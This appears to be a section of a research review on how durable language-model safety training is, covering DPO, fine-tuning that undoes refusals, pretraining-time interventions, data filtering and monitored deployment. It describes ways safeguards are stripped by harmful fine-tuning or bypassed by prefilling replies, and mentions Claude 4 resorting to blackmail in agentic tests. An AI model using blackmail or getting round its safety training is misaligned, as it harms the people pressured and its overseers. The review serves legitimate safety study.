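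Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. They repeated the training on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, then turned down only the toxic neurons in the original models, by as much as training had. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity that training achieved. The rest came from small shifts in a large number of neurons, including some that push away from toxic language. The vectors again barely changed, so the finding that preference training leaves toxic components in place still stands. But it is now doubtful that a handful of neurons explains most of the effect, particularly in larger models.

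Neither team compared its model with one whose pretraining data contained no abuse. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would still learn many of the same words, and it might develop some of the same neurons.

### Whether models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a reason why safety training comes undone so easily. They treat a model as a compressor of all the text it has trained on. When further training disturbs it, the model does best overall by preserving its fit to the largest dataset. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measures of how poorly the model compresses each. As the amount of new data $l$ grows,

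$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \cdot \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

$\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 130 times as many tokens as it was post-trained on, so, ignoring the constant, it would lose what it learned in post-training about 130 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. The theorem assumes the model compresses all the data jointly, but real models train on data in sequence, and the most recent data may have more influence than its size suggests.

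The team's experiments partly support the theory. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety initially dropped faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers also saved versions of a model during fine-tuning. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers, although some differences were under 1%. The loss may also have been lower simply because the earlier version's answers were easier to predict.

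The unsafe examples trained the models towards bad behavior, so this tested how quickly someone can undo safety training. An appendix to *Alignment Pretraining* tested what happens when someone fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, as a customer might. After post-training, the researchers trained their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, nearly a fifth as much as in supervised fine-tuning. If the models were elastic in Ji and colleagues' sense, their rates of misaligned choices should have moved back towards those of the base models. Instead, the rates generally stayed where they were after post-training.

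The researchers take this as evidence that good behavior learned in pretraining is durable. It is equally good evidence that the effects of post-training last. Post-training had lowered the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices, partly repairing behavior the model learned from missed documents. That improvement also persisted through a good deal of harmless training.

The test was fairly mild, because the models had already trained on similar questions and code. It also measured choices between two actions, whereas Qi and colleagues measured refusals. A refusal depends heavily on a few opening tokens, and fine-tuning on summaries teaches a model to start on the task immediately. That may be why the Llama 2 chat model lost some of its safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data and these models didn't.

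Harmless-looking data can also do more damage than this. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early usually prevents it. In one example, a model became misaligned after 40 training steps, but stopping at step 8 preserved both its alignment and its performance on the coding task. How long a repair lasts therefore depends on the customer's data and on how many steps the customer trains for.

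It is harder to tell whether fixes hold in situations unlike the training data, because most of these experiments used short, single replies. *Alignment Pretraining* cites research in which post-training safeguards broke down in long conversations and in agentic tasks. Claude 4, whose safety training was almost entirely chat, resorted to blackmail in agentic tests, which fits this pattern. Shallow alignment may be part of the reason. An agent halfway through a harmful task has already written a lot of text leading towards its completion, much like a chat model whose reply begins with 40 tokens of a harmful answer. In that case, the fix failed because it never covered the situation, not because later training undid it.

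### Changes made during pretraining

The idea of building good behavior into pretraining predates most of this evidence. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In their most successful method, a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker before the sentence to label it good or bad. When the trained model continued from the good marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

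They also gave ordinary models the same kind of training afterward, in one case for 1.6 billion tokens, about half as many as in pretraining. These models remained considerably more toxic. Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better to teach good behavior from the start than to let a model learn bad behavior and then try to remove it. They weren't arguing for filtering, though, since their model read all the toxic text and learned to label it. The comparison also measures how complete a repair is and gives little evidence of how long it lasts. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones have since responded well to much less post-training.

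Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested durability more directly. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They added refusal dialogues and rewritten versions of the harmful documents to text that a filter had judged safe, and for some models they also added tags marking harmful content. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, and the models with a later start saw only safe text until then. One model saw only safe text throughout, so it serves as a stand-in for strict filtering. All the models then had the same instruction training, which included safety examples, followed by training on grade-school mathematics.

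Before instruction training, with ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest. After the mathematics training, the best starting point seems to have been earlier. The paper's abstract gives it as 20% to 60%, but its account of this test gives about 20%, and a caption gives either 0% or 20%. When the developer used the tags to steer the model away from harmful text, starting at the beginning worked best.

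Models that started earlier also saw more of the added text, so timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues note that more text didn't consistently make a model safer. Their results suggest that a developer can wait a while before adding it, but that waiting until 60% of the way through pretraining may make the benefit easier to undo.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, to stop after every passage and judge whether the text so far is safe. Some models learned this habit from 100 billion tokens of pretraining text with such judgments inserted and practiced it again in post-training, while others learned it only in post-training. Both groups kept the habit when fine-tuned on harmless examples. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, the models that had learned it only in post-training soon lost it, while those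 that had also learned it in pretraining kept it longer.

But it lasted only when the developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's training data and started each reply with a prompt to make a safety judgment. Without those two measures, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Teaching a behavior during pretraining made it more durable, but not enough to protect a model whose weights anyone can retrain.

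The effects of filtering out knowledge have sometimes lasted longer, as with the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*. But very little further training undid the effect that Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter had on text prediction.

### Whether durability makes over-removal harder to repair

If a filter's effect is hard to undo, then knowledge it removed by mistake should also be hard to restore. This follows directly when the training data and method are the same, so a developer who praises a filter for resisting attackers should expect its mistakes to be hard to repair.

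In practice the developer may need less effort than an attacker, because the developer has the removed documents and can repeat midtraining. The size of the difference is unknown.

Sam and colleagues added rewritten versions of removed documents at different times, so their models give a rough indication of whether post-training fixes last as long as changes made in pretraining. They also gave the models a trivia test.

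| When rewritten documents were added | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| From the start | 12.7% |
| After 20% of training | 10.0% |
| After 60% of training | 5.8% |
| Never | 6.0% |

Adding the documents for the last 40% of training, or 240 billion tokens of the overall mixture, didn't improve the model's recall of trivia. This is weak evidence that late restoration is difficult, since the added text was rewritten and partly consisted of refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, adding similar text from the start slightly lowered trivia scores, so the differences here may have another cause. Scores on the other six benchmarks in Sam and colleagues' study varied much less.

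The inference also depends on how much the filter removes. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which they could label every harmful statement correctly. They treated stating that a drug leads to heart failure as acceptable, since a patient might need to know, but naming the drug to someone who wanted to cause heart failure as harmful. One filter removed exactly the harmful statements. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still complied with 43.2% of harmful requests, because it could work out the answers from what remained. A stricter filter, which removed every mention of a harmful effect, brought the rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

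The narrow filter impaired the model only slightly but was easy to undo, while the broad filter lasted and impaired it badly. These were tiny models in an invented world, but the result fits the pattern that Casper and colleagues' review found in ordinary text. A developer who wants a durable filter will therefore tend to over-remove in the way that is hardest to repair.

### Whether shallow training only hides a miss

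If post-training is shallow, it can quickly hide what a model learned from a missed document but can't remove it. The evidence supports this for facts. A model that learned the poison-extraction method from the gardening thread can learn from a few hundred examples to open with a refusal. Once something gets the model past that opening, the rest of the answer is about as likely as it was before. Deeper training makes the answer harder to reach, but Qi and colleagues' deeper version still failed after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

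For behavior, it matters less that post-training only hides the effects of what the filter missed, because a model that has never read abuse can still quickly learn to produce it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering out toxic text gave no consistent protection against its attacks. If a few examples can make even a well-filtered model abusive, then a repair that a few examples can undo isn't much worse than perfect filtering.

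A shallow repair can still last. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* kept their improved behavior through 728 million tokens of harmless training, and Qi and colleagues preserved refusals by protecting the first five tokens of each response. How long post-training hides the effects of a missed document depends largely on who can train the model further and for what purpose.

### When hiding is enough

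A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit most of the ways users get around a shallow repair. It can stop users from writing the start of a reply or changing the sampling settings, and it can check answers before sending them. It can also see repeated attempts. If each attempt to get the extraction method had an independent 3% chance of working, 23 attempts would give a user slightly better than even odds. Real attempts aren't independent, but a refusal that works 97% of the time is much safer when someone notices a user's first few failed attempts.

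Hiding bad behavior learned from missed documents is usually enough on a monitored service. If a chatbot insults one user in ten thousand, the company can apologize and retrain it. But hiding the most dangerous facts has to work almost every time, including in long agentic tasks that the safety training may not have covered, because a user who gets a method for making a serious weapon even once has it permanently.

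Services that let customers fine-tune a model are riskier, but the company still controls the process. It can limit how much fine-tuning changes the opening tokens of the model's responses, as Qi and colleagues did, or mix in its own safety examples, as Li, Tang and colleagues did. It can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone running the model can leave these protections out. The rise from 7% to 79.5% in Li, Tang and colleagues' experiment shows how much their model relied on them. To keep a dangerous fact out of reach, the developer then needs a model that never learned it, and the rest of the training data must not make it easy to work out. For a habit such as mocking people, filtering offers little extra protection against someone who wants the model to be abusive. The developer can still aim for a repair that survives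 ordinary, harmless fine-tuning, which is what most people who download the model will do.
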